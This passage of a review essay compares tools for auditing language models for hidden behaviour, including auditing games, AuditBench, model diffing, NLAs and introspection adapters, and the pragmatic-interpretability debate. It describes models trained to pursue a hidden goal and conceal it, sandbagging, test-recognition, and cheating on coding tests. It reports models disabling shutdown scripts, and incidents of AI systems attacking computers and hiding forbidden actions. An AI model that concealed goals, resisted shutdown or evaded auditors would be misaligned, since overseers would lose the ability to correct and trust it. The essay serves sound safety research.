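Flow-NLA made fewer unsupported claims and kept almost as much information about the source, so the standard loss causes some of the conflict. Predictions of whether the model would answer, refuse or ask for clarification got slightly worse for Qwen and Apertus and slightly better for Gemma. But Flow-NLA mostly keeps unsupported claims near their starting rate, and well over half of its claims still lack support.

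Dingeto instead trains the model under study to keep chosen facts easy to read from its activations. New verbalisers then output those facts correctly almost every time in the artificial tasks, but only 44–46% of the time on the small language model Pythia-160M. As with built-in concepts, someone has to choose the facts in advance and retrain the model.

A more direct remedy would be to reward the verbaliser for claims that the source text supports. Lek and colleagues decided against this because it would push explanations towards what a reader could already find in the text and away from what only the activation contains.

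## Which tools help an auditor find hidden behaviour?

An explanation with many false claims can still help an auditor who can check them. Researchers test this with auditing games. One group trains a model to have a hidden behaviour, and auditors who don't know what it is try to find it. Comparing auditors with different tools shows how much each tool adds.

### Four teams and one hidden goal

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a game in which four teams of researchers audited a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that had a hidden goal of pleasing reward models. A reward model is an AI system that scores a chatbot's answers during training, in place of human judges. The game's designers invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate. They trained Haiku on documents that presented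 these errors as real, then trained it to exploit 47 of them and never to admit why. It also exploited the other five, which suggests it had learned the general goal and not just 47 habits.

Each team received one example of the odd behaviour and had to explain its cause and list the rest. Three teams succeeded after finding the few training documents that described the errors. The fourth team, which had no access to the training data, failed. That failure could have had other causes, but AI agents without the data later did badly too.

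The best team found the documents with an SAE after 90 minutes of work by one researcher. The researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI model with worrying behaviours and looked through the active features until finding one that fired on text about reward-model errors. Anthropic then found the documents just as well by putting the same sentence into a semantic search, which ranks training documents by how close their meaning is to a query.

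The SAE revealed something that semantic search missed when the auditor started from an odd answer instead of a suspicion. A semantic search for an omelette recipe with chocolate in it returned only recipes, but some of the SAE features active while the model wrote the recipe were for reward-model errors. Switching those features on and off showed that they helped cause the model to add chocolate.

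### Replacing the teams with agents

People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Later in 2025, Anthropic gave the same task to an investigator agent, an AI agent that could chat with the target, search its training data and read SAE features. A single agent won 13% of the time and tended to fixate on its first ideas. When the researchers ran many agents at once and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

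If runs were independent and someone could always recognise a correct report, four runs would give a success rate of 1 − 0.87⁴, or about 43%. So either pooling many runs lost some correct answers, or the agents kept making the same mistakes. The researchers also developed the agent on this game, so it might do worse on a new one.

The agents' success depended on the SAE's training data. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, agents could win with an SAE trained on the same data as the target model, but failed with one whose training text left out the documents about reward-model errors. An auditor from outside the company would rarely have all of a model's training data.

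### AuditBench

Testing tools on one target can't show which of them work in general. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 targets from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, covering 14 hidden behaviours. Some of the behaviours, such as flattery, appear in most conversations, while others need a trigger. For example, one model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers but treats everyone else normally.

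Each behaviour comes in four versions, because the training varied in two ways. Sheshadri and colleagues planted the behaviour either with 3,000 example conversations, mixed with as many ordinary ones, or with 40,000 documents describing the model behaving this way. They then trained the model to keep the behaviour secret. The weaker secrecy training only gave it examples of answers that revealed nothing, while the stronger kind also penalised answers that revealed the behaviour. Before secrecy training, the document-trained models admitted their behaviour on about 51% of test prompts, and the conversation-trained models on about 9%. The stronger training reduced these rates to about 2% and 1%.

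The investigator agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the target. In 12 of the 13 configurations it also had one extra tool. Black-box tools work only through the target's inputs and outputs:

- Prefilling forces the target to begin its answer with words that the agent chooses.
- User sampling makes the target write the user's next message instead of its own.
- Text completion removes the chat format, so that the target simply continues a piece of text.
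- Petri, a separate auditing agent, supplies records of its own conversations with the target.

Prefilling, user sampling and text completion each also had a "scaffolded" version, in which a helper model wrote many varied prompts, ran them all on the target and gave the agent the results.

The five white-box tools read or change the target's activations. They are SAEs, activation oracles, two kinds of steering, and the logit lens, which treats an activation from the middle of the network as if it were the final one and lists the words the network would then be most likely to output.

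The agent had to make ten guesses after writing 25,000 tokens, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right. Each configuration had 896 runs, 16 on each target.

| Tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| The same three techniques without the helper model | 34.5–35.0% |
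| Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The white-box tools helped mainly on the easiest targets, the document-trained models with weaker secrecy training. The success rate there averaged 46.9% across the five tools, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. The tools made almost no difference on conversation-trained models with weaker secrecy training, and they lowered the success rate by about 3.5 to 4 percentage points on models with stronger secrecy training. Of the five tools, activation oracles and one kind of steering did best. SAEs and the logit lens gave little benefit on any type of target.

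The best tool also depended heavily on the target model. Scaffolded text completion succeeded 86.6% and 82.6% of the time on the two groups of document-trained models. Its overall rate was 58.0%, which implies an average of about 31% on the conversation-trained models. The difference may arise because continuing raw text partly brings back the documents that planted the behaviour. On conversation-trained models with stronger secrecy training, the average across all tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points.

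Averages also hide large differences between behaviours. In one group of models that argue against AI regulation, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with SAEs, which surfaced features related to AI governance and criticism of government. It succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles, and in 15 each with scaffolded prefilling and text completion. None of the white-box tools helped with the models that favour Anthropic researchers. With scaffolded user sampling, the agent found that behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the models with weaker secrecy training. This tool makes the target write the user's messages, and the agent succeeded because the target produced users who said they worked at Anthropic.

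Petri lowered the overall success rate, but agents with its records found some behaviours that agents with chat alone often missed. They identified a habit of deferring to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for chat alone, but found an excessive concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs, compared with 60. Because each tool works better for some behaviours, an auditor would do better to use both in separate runs.

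### Why good evidence can fail to help an agent

Sheshadri and colleagues also scored each tool without an agent, by asking a language model whether the tool's output contained enough information to identify the hidden behaviour. Tools that did well on this test often failed to improve the agent's results. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three causes.

Agents often underuse good tools or use them poorly. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never used it. When agents could prefill the target's response, they often chose opening words that the target would probably have written anyway. In the scaffolded versions, a helper model fixes this by producing varied prompts automatically.

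Noisy output also distracts agents from methods that would have worked. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and half of them used those questions to pursue ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agents investigated these false leads. On the easiest targets, Petri lowered the agent's score by 5 points and honesty steering lowered it by 11.

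The remaining cause is that agents often fail to turn useful evidence into the right hypothesis. One target model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that returns the expected test answers. The SAE showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, which are closely related to this behaviour, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Agents also misinterpreted evidence in plain English. Petri's summaries of a model that grows more and more cheerful described the rising enthusiasm directly, but agents mistook it for flattery.

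These causes limit what an auditor can learn from the usual measures of legibility. An automated interpretability score doesn't measure whether an investigator would pick the right feature out of hundreds and ask the right question next.

### Natural language autoencoders in the 2025 game

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues returned to the model with the hidden goal of pleasing reward models and tested whether NLAs could reveal that goal. They trained an NLA and an SAE at the same layer, using only general text, without the documents about reward-model errors. An investigator agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then audited the target with different sets of tools. An audit succeeded only if the agent's report went beyond listing odd habits and established that the target had learned about its reward-model biases as a documented phenomenon.

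When agents had no training data, those with an NLA won between 12% and 15% of the time, according to Anthropic, while those without one won less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent got the target to put chocolate in a recipe, applied the NLA across the answer and found text that described the behaviour as a known reward-model bias. The SAE showed a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the underlying idea, and it did not reliably help in any configuration.

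When agents could search all of the training data, adding an NLA raised their success rate. Unexpectedly, they did better still when they could search only the early training data, which contained the revealing documents, and the NLA then added nothing. The agents seemed to assume that the problem came from the later stages of training. When they had data from those stages, they mostly searched it instead of the early data.

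Two details make the NLA's success harder to interpret. The NLA started as a copy of the target, so its weights already held some knowledge of the documents, and part of what it wrote may have come from those weights rather than from the activation. The researchers also changed an earlier grading rule to give credit for evidence from the model's internals, which they found the old rule undervalued. That change was reasonable, but it favours tools like the NLA. NLAs mainly helped agents connect an odd habit to its cause, and did not significantly increase the number of habits the agents found.

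### Comparing a model with its earlier version

An auditor can use model diffing to find what changed between two models, usually a fine-tuned model and its base model. *SVD on weight differences for model auditing* describes a simple version. The auditor subtracts the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's, which leaves one matrix of changes for each part of the network. The auditor then keeps only the strongest direction in each matrix, adds this reduced change to the base model, and asks the resulting model about its unusual traits.

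This might work because the matrices of the AuditBench models have few strong directions. Stable rank measures this by dividing the sum of the squared singular values by the largest squared singular value. For example, a matrix with singular values 5 and 1 has a stable rank of 26/25, or 1.04. Most of the matrices in the study had a stable rank between 1 and 2. The strongest direction may hold the planted behaviour, and the weaker ones may hold the effects of the secrecy training. If so, the method removes the secrecy and leaves the behaviour. The researchers call this explanation speculative.

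The method succeeded on 85–98% of attempts with document-trained models but only 18–38% with conversation-trained ones. The agent that made the guesses ran on GPT-5, not the model used in AuditBench, so these rates aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones. The model from the 2025 game has dozens of planted habits. Keeping one direction revealed none of them, while keeping three directions revealed three habits and led the agent to suspect reward models.

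*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* adds a black-box method, adversarial decoding, which exaggerates the differences between the scores that the fine-tuned model and a reference model give to each possible next token. The text can then include words that the fine-tuned model favours slightly more than the reference but would normally never produce. This method performed about as well as keeping the strongest direction. It also worked when a model with a safety prompt replaced the base model as the reference.

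Model diffing doesn't seem to require reading a model's internals. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) found that an improved method using only a language model did about as well as one that used SAEs, and usually described differences at a more abstract level. *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* reports that when the change was subtle, agents comparing two models did better than agents examining one. They still failed to find the intended behaviour in a model trained to keep it secret, which the paper attributes to the model rather than the agents.

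### Training a model to report on itself

An introspection adapter is a small set of extra weights that makes a fine-tuned model describe what it has learned. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained one on hundreds of models with known planted behaviours, all made from the same base model. When they attached it to the AuditBench models, agents with this tool succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best white-box tool in their comparison. The revised AuditBench figure for scaffolded text completion is 58.0%, so the adapter's lead may be only about one percentage point.

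With the adapter, answers from a rebuilt version of the 2025 target also revealed 16 of its 52 habits, compared with 2 without it. But they never revealed the cause of the habits, which was that the model was trying to please reward models. The NLA helped find that cause but didn't help list the habits.

### Did more faithful, readable or stable tools find more?

The most successful tools on AuditBench produce a lot of varied text from the target and leave the agent to notice what is odd, without decomposing the network. An auditor can therefore find planted behaviours without an account of the model's internals, and the studies give only limited evidence about which kind of account is best.

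A direct link to the activations, which is one narrow sense of faithfulness, didn't predict a tool's success. SAEs have that link and, unlike NLAs and activation oracles, don't invent details. Yet the NLA beat the SAE in the 2026 test, and activation oracles beat SAEs on AuditBench. The agents could check a lead by questioning the target, so a false one wasted only a few questions. Honesty steering, however, produced false leads so often that the agents did worse with it than with chat alone.

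AuditBench's scoring also understates the harm of false claims, because each agent gets ten guesses and loses nothing for nine wrong ones. Every target has a planted behaviour, so the benchmark can't measure how often a tool would lead an auditor to accuse a harmless model. Shenoy and colleagues provide some relevant evidence from a test on models that sandbag, or deliberately underperform. With the adapter attached, these models reported sandbagging in 33.0% of responses, while similar models that did not sandbag reported it in 15.8%. If one model in ten sandbagged, a single such report would raise the probability that a model was sandbagging from 10% to only about 19%.

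Tools that produce sentences generally helped more than tools that list features or words, but Petri's summaries and the answers of honesty-steered models, which are also easy to read, each made the agents less successful. The NLA's text contained the idea of reward-model bias and no SAE feature did, so the two tools differed in content as well as form. Nobody has tested the same content in more and less readable forms, which would separate the effect of readability from that of content.

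There is almost no evidence on whether more stable tools find more hidden behaviour. AuditBench used one collection of SAEs for its SAE tool, so it can't show whether features that reappear across seeds are better leads. The analyst's choice of layer clearly did matter. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained an NLA at a later layer of the 2025 target, its text named specific biases but never mentioned reward models. Two auditors who chose different layers could therefore reach different conclusions about the same model.

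Fitting a tool more closely to its target can also make it less effective. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, oracles trained on activations from models that kept a word secret were worse at recovering the word than an ordinary oracle.

### Planted behaviours and natural ones

All the success rates above come from models in which researchers planted a behaviour by fine-tuning, and the rates depend on the fine-tuning method. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, planted three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, in small models using seven training methods. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Activation oracles, steering and the logit lens still did much better on some models than others, and no training method consistently produced the models that were easiest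 to audit. Quirks were often harder to find when the researchers mixed examples of the quirk into the model's original training, which is closer to how an unwanted behaviour would arise by accident. They left SAEs out of the main results because the SAEs gave so little signal.

Fine-tuning can also damage a model in ways that affect how well the tools work. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) re-examined 19 of these models and found that the logit lens revealed more about those that had kept more of the base model's general knowledge, with a rank correlation of 0.76. A tool may therefore do poorly because the model it was tested on was damaged. But the other study found that more natural training made quirks harder to find, so it isn't clear whether today's benchmarks overstate or understate how well the tools work.

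There is reason to expect worse results on natural behaviours than on planted quirks. A planted quirk often shows up in the activations as a concept unrelated to the prompt, such as a secret word, so an auditor can look for whatever doesn't belong. But Karvonen and colleagues point out that the cause of a natural behaviour is usually in the prompt itself. Their study of natural behaviours found no benefit from SAEs, NLAs or activation oracles, even when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced Claude Opus 4.8 as the agent, or when Claude Fable 5 spent a night trying to improve how the agents used the tools.

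That study also re-examined four published cases in which an NLA had suggested the cause of a strange behaviour, including the English prompts that received Russian answers. In each case, Claude Opus could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone. The researchers might therefore have thought of the cause without the NLA, though it may have helped them decide which guess to pursue. NLAs and some white-box tools did help agents find planted behaviours, so Barez and colleagues overstate the result when they cite the study as showing that current mechanistic tools give interpretability agents no clear gains.

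There is even less evidence about human auditors. The 2025 game had only four teams, and later studies used agents. If an agent ignores a useful tool in most of its runs, its results may understate how much the tool would help an experienced person. AuditBench's agent also ran on a small model, and a stronger model might use the same evidence better.

One recent method has found natural behaviours as well as planted ones, but it requires the auditor to name a suspicion first. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, train a model on blatant examples of the suspected behaviour while updating only a small random share of the trainable weights. A model that already has the behaviour in some contexts should need fewer weights to show it openly. Their score is

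*R* = (behaviour after training a share *p* of the weights) / (behaviour after training all of them).

An earlier search through many prompts found that the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes falsely claims to have run code, but found no prompts that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of the weights, *R* was 0.64 for the false claims about code and 0.00 for the other two behaviours. The auditor doesn't need to know which prompts trigger a behaviour.

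The method also distinguished seven AuditBench models from an ordinary model, even when the training examples were only related to the hidden behaviour. Kane and colleagues chose those seven partly because the models showed their behaviour clearly. They have not yet compared the method with other tools in a realistic audit.

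## Which goal should govern tools built for safety audits?

The best tools on AuditBench found hidden behaviour without decomposing the network, which might suggest that usefulness is the only goal an auditor needs. Interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have moved towards putting usefulness first. Other researchers think this could leave auditors with tools that fail on the most important cases.

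Much of the argument is about what researchers should work on, and a research field can accept many failed projects for the sake of one breakthrough. The auditor's question is somewhat different, because an auditor has to choose among the tools available before the model is released.

### The case for usefulness

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) announced that DeepMind's team had stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team now starts from a safety problem that it expects to matter in future systems, such as models behaving better when they recognise a test. It then picks a proxy task, which is a measurable version of the problem in a current model. It tries the simplest methods first, such as prompting, steering, probes or reading the model's written reasoning, and develops new ones only if these fail.

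The main example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed no misaligned behaviour in the company's usual tests because it had become much better at recognising them. Jack Lindsey's team took the difference between the model's activations on two prompts, one about being in a test and one about talking to a real user, and subtracted that difference from its activations while the tests ran. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. SAEs did no better than this simple method, although Nanda and colleagues say that in 2024 they would have predicted SAEs would help with a concept as abstract as being tested.

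The team also regrets how it judged its own SAE research. In early 2024, it worked on lowering reconstruction error at a given sparsity, but nobody could say how much error was acceptable or what a lower error would make possible. The team learned far more from practical tests, such as the comparison with linear probes for detecting harmful requests.

Another case is closer to an audit. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems on a computer that was due to shut down before the model finished, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown. The team investigated by reading the model's written reasoning and clarifying its instructions, without needing to examine its activations. The reasoning suggested that the model was confused about which instruction came first, and it always complied when told that shutdown took priority over everything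 else. This explanation may not carry over to other models, since the research group Palisade found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted shutdown after the same clarification.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar change at Anthropic. The team's main aim had been to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. It now focuses on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on research that describes models' thinking at other levels of detail. Its priorities include monitoring for misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't put into words and finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour.

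One reason is that models' written reasoning may be getting less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another reason is a series of real incidents, such as AI systems launching cyberattacks on people and computers and trying to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators often need to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted, and they have to explain this to the public.

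Both teams put usefulness first, but Anthropic's reasons weaken one part of DeepMind's advice. Reading the model's written reasoning solved the shutdown case, but it would have failed if the model had reasoned silently. A simple method can therefore win every comparison today and lose its value within a few model generations. Neither team draws this conclusion, but an auditor therefore shouldn't drop a tool that reads activations just because a simpler method beat it on last year's models.

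### When the test case isn't the real case

An audit is largely meant to find problems that nobody has specified, but a proxy task needs a specified problem. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that a tool can do well on a proxy and still fail at the real goal. For example, a lie detector that reacts only to explicit admissions such as "I should lie now" would do very well on a benchmark full of them but miss strategic deception. They advise researchers to keep looking for ways the proxy and the real goal could differ, to test on different data, and to replace a proxy that no longer tracks the goal. This helps with failures that someone can imagine, but it can't reveal that a tool has stopped working on a kind of behaviour that isn't in anyone's test set.

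A comment under the post gives a plausible example. Prefilling works on current models partly because they don't check for it, and more capable models may detect it. The commenter suggested teaching a test model about prefilling and checking whether the technique still works. The person who replied supported building artificial models to test one narrow expectation like this, but doubted that exploring them without a specific question would reveal much about real models. The suggestion matters for audits because scaffolded prefilling was one of the three best tools on AuditBench.

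*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a blog post by yogesh, argues that research on a model's internals takes more resources than other methods, so if the two compete, only the internals work that beats those methods will survive. Researchers then stop asking separately whether they have learned anything about the model. The post also expects natural language autoencoders (NLAs) to fail as science, and possibly as safety tools, because their claims are untraceable and sometimes invented. The prediction about safety looks too pessimistic so far, since NLAs helped agents win the 2025 auditing game without its training data. The argument about incentives is stronger, because if researchers abandon every tool that loses to reading the model's written reasoning, they may have no replacement when that method fails.

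### Does an auditor need full understanding?

In a personal essay, *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, OpenAI researcher Leo Gao (2025) defends the older ambition. Gao compares behavioural experiments to finding a software bug by printing out a few values at a time. Each experiment gives a little information, and the resulting picture can be misleading. Understanding the mechanism is like opening a debugger, which can show at once that several assumptions were wrong. That understanding would help most when two explanations predict the same behaviour, as they would if a model were hiding its aims. Gao also expects future systems to be very different from today's, and argues that people who know why a safety method works are more likely to see when it will stop working.

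A 2022 explanation of indirect object identification involved over 1,500 channels across more than two dozen attention heads, and left out the MLP blocks. Gao and colleagues can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about six channels and neurons. But they do so in models that they train from scratch to have sparse connections, and an auditor usually has to examine a model that somebody else has already trained. Gao guesses that the method could be extended to existing models. In *on optimism for interpretability*, Goodfire expresses confidence that people can build the tools to make frontier systems understandable, although the company has a commercial interest in saying so.

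A commenter on Gao's essay questions whether full understanding is possible even in principle, arguing that no person can hold all the detail of a large model. Looking up the detail for one question at a time doesn't solve this, the commenter argues, because being certain of an answer requires showing that nothing elsewhere in the network overturns it. If the answer only has to be well supported, the commenter finds it unclear how the ambitious approach differs from the pragmatic one. Suzuki and Wang's theorem supports the claim that no person can hold all the detail, since a completely faithful explanation of a model with complex outputs can't be short. According to the podcast host Robert Wiblin, Nanda no longer sees a path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking.

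Auditors can't demand full faithfulness today because no existing tool would qualify. According to Gao, every existing technique scores zero on the strictest tests researchers can devise, so researchers use weaker tests to measure progress.

The auditor can require only that a particular claim about the model be faithful. "The model disables the script because it ranks the maths task above the shutdown" is a claim about one cause of one behaviour, and an experiment can test it even if the rest of the network is unexplained. The experiment can still miss a second cause. A network may also compensate for a removed component, an effect called self-repair, which Nanda and colleagues list among the obstacles to complete reverse engineering. An experimenter who removed only that component could wrongly conclude that it did nothing.

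### Findings that outsiders can check

The main argument for legibility is that developers and regulators have to act on what an auditor reports. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) gives the example of a model that puts a serious security hole into important monitoring code, possibly because it was confused. Nanda doesn't expect a proper response unless someone can make a rigorous case about what happened, why, and whether it matters.

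Reports in plain language are the easiest for outsiders to read. The *Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026), from Oxford, gives the example of a family doctor using AI for diagnosis, and suggests that users might query and edit models in natural language, partly because many SAE features are neither interpretable nor useful. But it also cites research showing that a model's written account of its reasoning doesn't reliably describe its internal computation, and calls for mechanistic checks. Audit tools can't put legibility first if the readable text may be false, and most of the claims in NLA explanations appear to be false.

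*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025) describes an AI assistant that is trained to predict a model's behaviour from its activations and is meant to be legible as well as accurate. An encoder compresses each activation into a short list of concepts, and a separate decoder answers questions using only that list. On this view, sparse features are valuable because people can inspect them, whether or not they undo superposition. The essay also proposes rewarding the assistant for how well a person performs with its help, with a language model standing in for the person if necessary.

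Denamganaï's argument about swapped words seems to apply here too, although nobody has published that application. The encoder and decoder train together, so they could come to use a concept in a sense other than its ordinary one. The decoder's predictions would stay accurate, but a person reading the same list would draw the wrong conclusion. Rewarding the assistant for a person's performance would reduce this risk, because the person would read the concept in its ordinary sense.

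Outsiders need to be able to understand a claim and its test, but not the technical tool output that first suggested them. In the shutdown case, anyone with access to Gemini could add the clarifying sentence to the prompt and count how often the model still disabled the script. An SAE feature without a good description could lead to an equally clear experiment.

### What has to stay the same

The case for putting stability first draws mostly on work about circuits and input rankings. In Mahale's study, different settings usually led to different statements about the same model. A regulator who received one of those statements would be relying partly on the analyst's choice of metric. If the random seed determines whether a tool reports a hidden goal, a decision based on the report alone also depends on the seed.

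None of this research shows that stability should outrank the other goals, and it shouldn't, because a tool that always reports "nothing found" is perfectly stable but useless for an audit. Keeping only the features that reappear across runs, as Gerasimov and colleagues did when they pooled SAEs, can cause a milder version of this problem. Suppose a feature that would expose a hidden goal appears in one SAE run in ten. Ten independent runs would have a 65% chance of finding it at least once, but an analyst who required it to appear in most of them would almost certainly discard it.

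If the auditor then questions the model, changes its activations and finds the goal in several ways, it doesn't matter that nine of the SAEs lacked the feature that suggested it, because only the confirmed claim has to be repeatable.

### Different goals at different stages

These arguments are easier to reconcile if an audit has separate stages, with different requirements, for finding a hypothesis, confirming it and making a public claim. Nanda and colleagues describe a similar approach in research. They report that Lindsey's team follows its curiosity when investigating a model and finds objective tasks more useful as a final check than as a guide along the way. Applying this idea to audits is an inference from that work and from the experiments on auditing tools.

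At the finding stage, a missed behaviour does more harm than a false lead, because auditors can rule out a false lead later but can't test a hypothesis that nobody thought of. Suppose each model has one hidden behaviour. A broad tool finds it in 80% of audits, with ten false leads per audit, while a cautious tool finds it in 40%, with one. The auditor tests every lead, and the test passes 90% of true leads and a small share of false ones.

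| Tool | Real behaviours confirmed in 10 audits | False findings if the test passes 5% of false leads | False findings if the test passes 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 7.2 | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| Cautious | 3.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The broad tool finds twice as much, but with the looser test, about two in five of its confirmed findings are false. An auditor who accepts many leads therefore needs a stricter test to confirm them. Checking leads also takes time, which is why the false confessions from honesty steering did so much harm on AuditBench.

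Confirming a hypothesis requires causal tests, and for these faithfulness should be the main goal. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes one such test. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 129 two-option questions perfectly, but its accuracy fell to 48.1% when each question came with a statement that the user intended harm. The researchers traced the drop to an interaction between harm-detection features and refusal features, which stopped the relevant attention heads from attending to the correct answer. When they turned down a single refusal feature, accuracy rose to 93%, recovering about 87% of the loss. This is good evidence that the feature controls the behaviour on these questions, though it doesn't show that the feature is the only cause. Anthropic presents the results as preliminary.

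A causal test can also create the behaviour it is supposed to reveal. Lindsey's team saw bad behaviour rise to 8% when they subtracted the test-recognition direction from Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations. That direction might have contained something related to misalignment, so subtracting it could have made a well-behaved model act badly. Nanda and colleagues don't think this happened, but they call it an important possibility to check. An auditor could subtract other directions of the same size for comparison, or look for a prompt that makes the test seem real and see whether the bad behaviour appears without any change to the activations.

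A public claim also needs to be reproducible. Another team should be able to repeat the confirming test with new prompts, its own settings and, where the tool involves training, a new seed. If the result appears only with the original SAE, the claim should be about that SAE, not the model.

A public claim that a model is safe usually rests on finding nothing, so the chance of missing a behaviour matters more than the number of false leads. Suppose one model in ten has a hidden behaviour and auditors never accuse a clean one. If an audit would find the behaviour 58% of the time, the overall success rate of AuditBench's best tool, a clean result lowers the probability of a hidden behaviour from 10% to about 4.5%. If the rate is 22%, roughly the average for all tools on the hardest models, a clean result lowers it only to about 8%. Reproducing a clean result with the same tools adds much less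 credibility than reproducing a positive finding, because the tools might miss the same behaviour every time.

### Where to set the minimum

Suppose an auditor chooses the most useful of the four invented tools used earlier, but only from those with a faithfulness of at least 0.7. The auditor would choose A, whose faithfulness is 0.90. If the minimum were 0.6, the auditor would choose D, whose faithfulness is 0.65. Anyone who prefers D can therefore get it by lowering the requirement slightly.

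The minimum faithfulness score therefore needs its own justification. Nanda and colleagues could not say how much reconstruction error is acceptable in an SAE, and the same problem applies to any faithfulness score. An auditor cannot interpret a score of 0.7 until someone works out what mistakes a tool with that score will cause.

Suppose the faithfulness score were the share of a tool's claims that pass a causal test. If each tool made 20 claims, two of A's and seven of D's would be false. An auditor with time to test all 20 could choose D and accept the five extra failures. An auditor who had to report the claims untested would have good reason to insist on A, or on a higher minimum that neither tool meets. The same auditor could reasonably use a minimum of 0.6 when looking for hypotheses and 0.9 when gathering evidence for a public report.

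The difference between D's score of 0.65 and a minimum of 0.7 may also be smaller than the variation between training seeds. An auditor who sets the minimum before seeing the scores, and decides in advance how to treat a tool whose confidence interval crosses it, can't adjust the rule to favour a particular tool.

### Using several tools together

An auditor can use more than one tool. Nanda and colleagues say interpretability can offer evidence with different sources of error, and they have found that methods that look inside a model can be wrong, just as behavioural methods can. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used other methods, including different interpretability techniques and changes to the prompt, to check the NLA findings from their audit of Claude Opus 4.6.

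Combining tools helps most when they miss different behaviours. Suppose two tools each miss 20 of 50 planted behaviours. If their misses were unrelated, both would miss about eight of the same behaviours, and the second tool would find 12 that the first missed. If both miss the same 16, the second tool adds only four. Some overlap is normal because some behaviours are harder for every tool to find. Developers of auditing benchmarks could publish how many behaviours each pair of tools misses in common, which would help an auditor choose tools to combine more than a ranking by average success would.

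Agreement between two tools is stronger evidence for a claim when their mistakes are independent. Suppose each tool supports 60% of true claims and 20% of false ones, and a claim starts with a 10% chance of being true. Support from one tool raises the chance to 25%. Support from a second, independent tool raises it to 50%. But if the second tool always makes the same mistakes as the first, the chance stays at 25%, even if the two reports look different.

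Tools can share mistakes. Two SAEs may start from the same seed. An NLA and an activation oracle may both infer a plausible detail from the surrounding topic, especially if both started as copies of the same language model. Two investigator agents may receive the same misleading summary. Agreement between an explanation and a search of the training data is usually stronger evidence than agreement between two such tools, because the explanation and the search can go wrong in different ways. Researchers had both an explanation and evidence from the training data for the English prompts that received Russian answers.

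Developers can also make a good tool less reliable by using it to train the model. A comment under Gao's essay warns that training on an interpretability signal rewards models for evading it. The effect should be slower if developers only use the signal to choose between training methods, but it may not disappear. If developers have used several tools in either way, a model could pass all of their checks for the same bad reason. An auditor would therefore benefit from keeping at least one tool that developers did not use while building the model.
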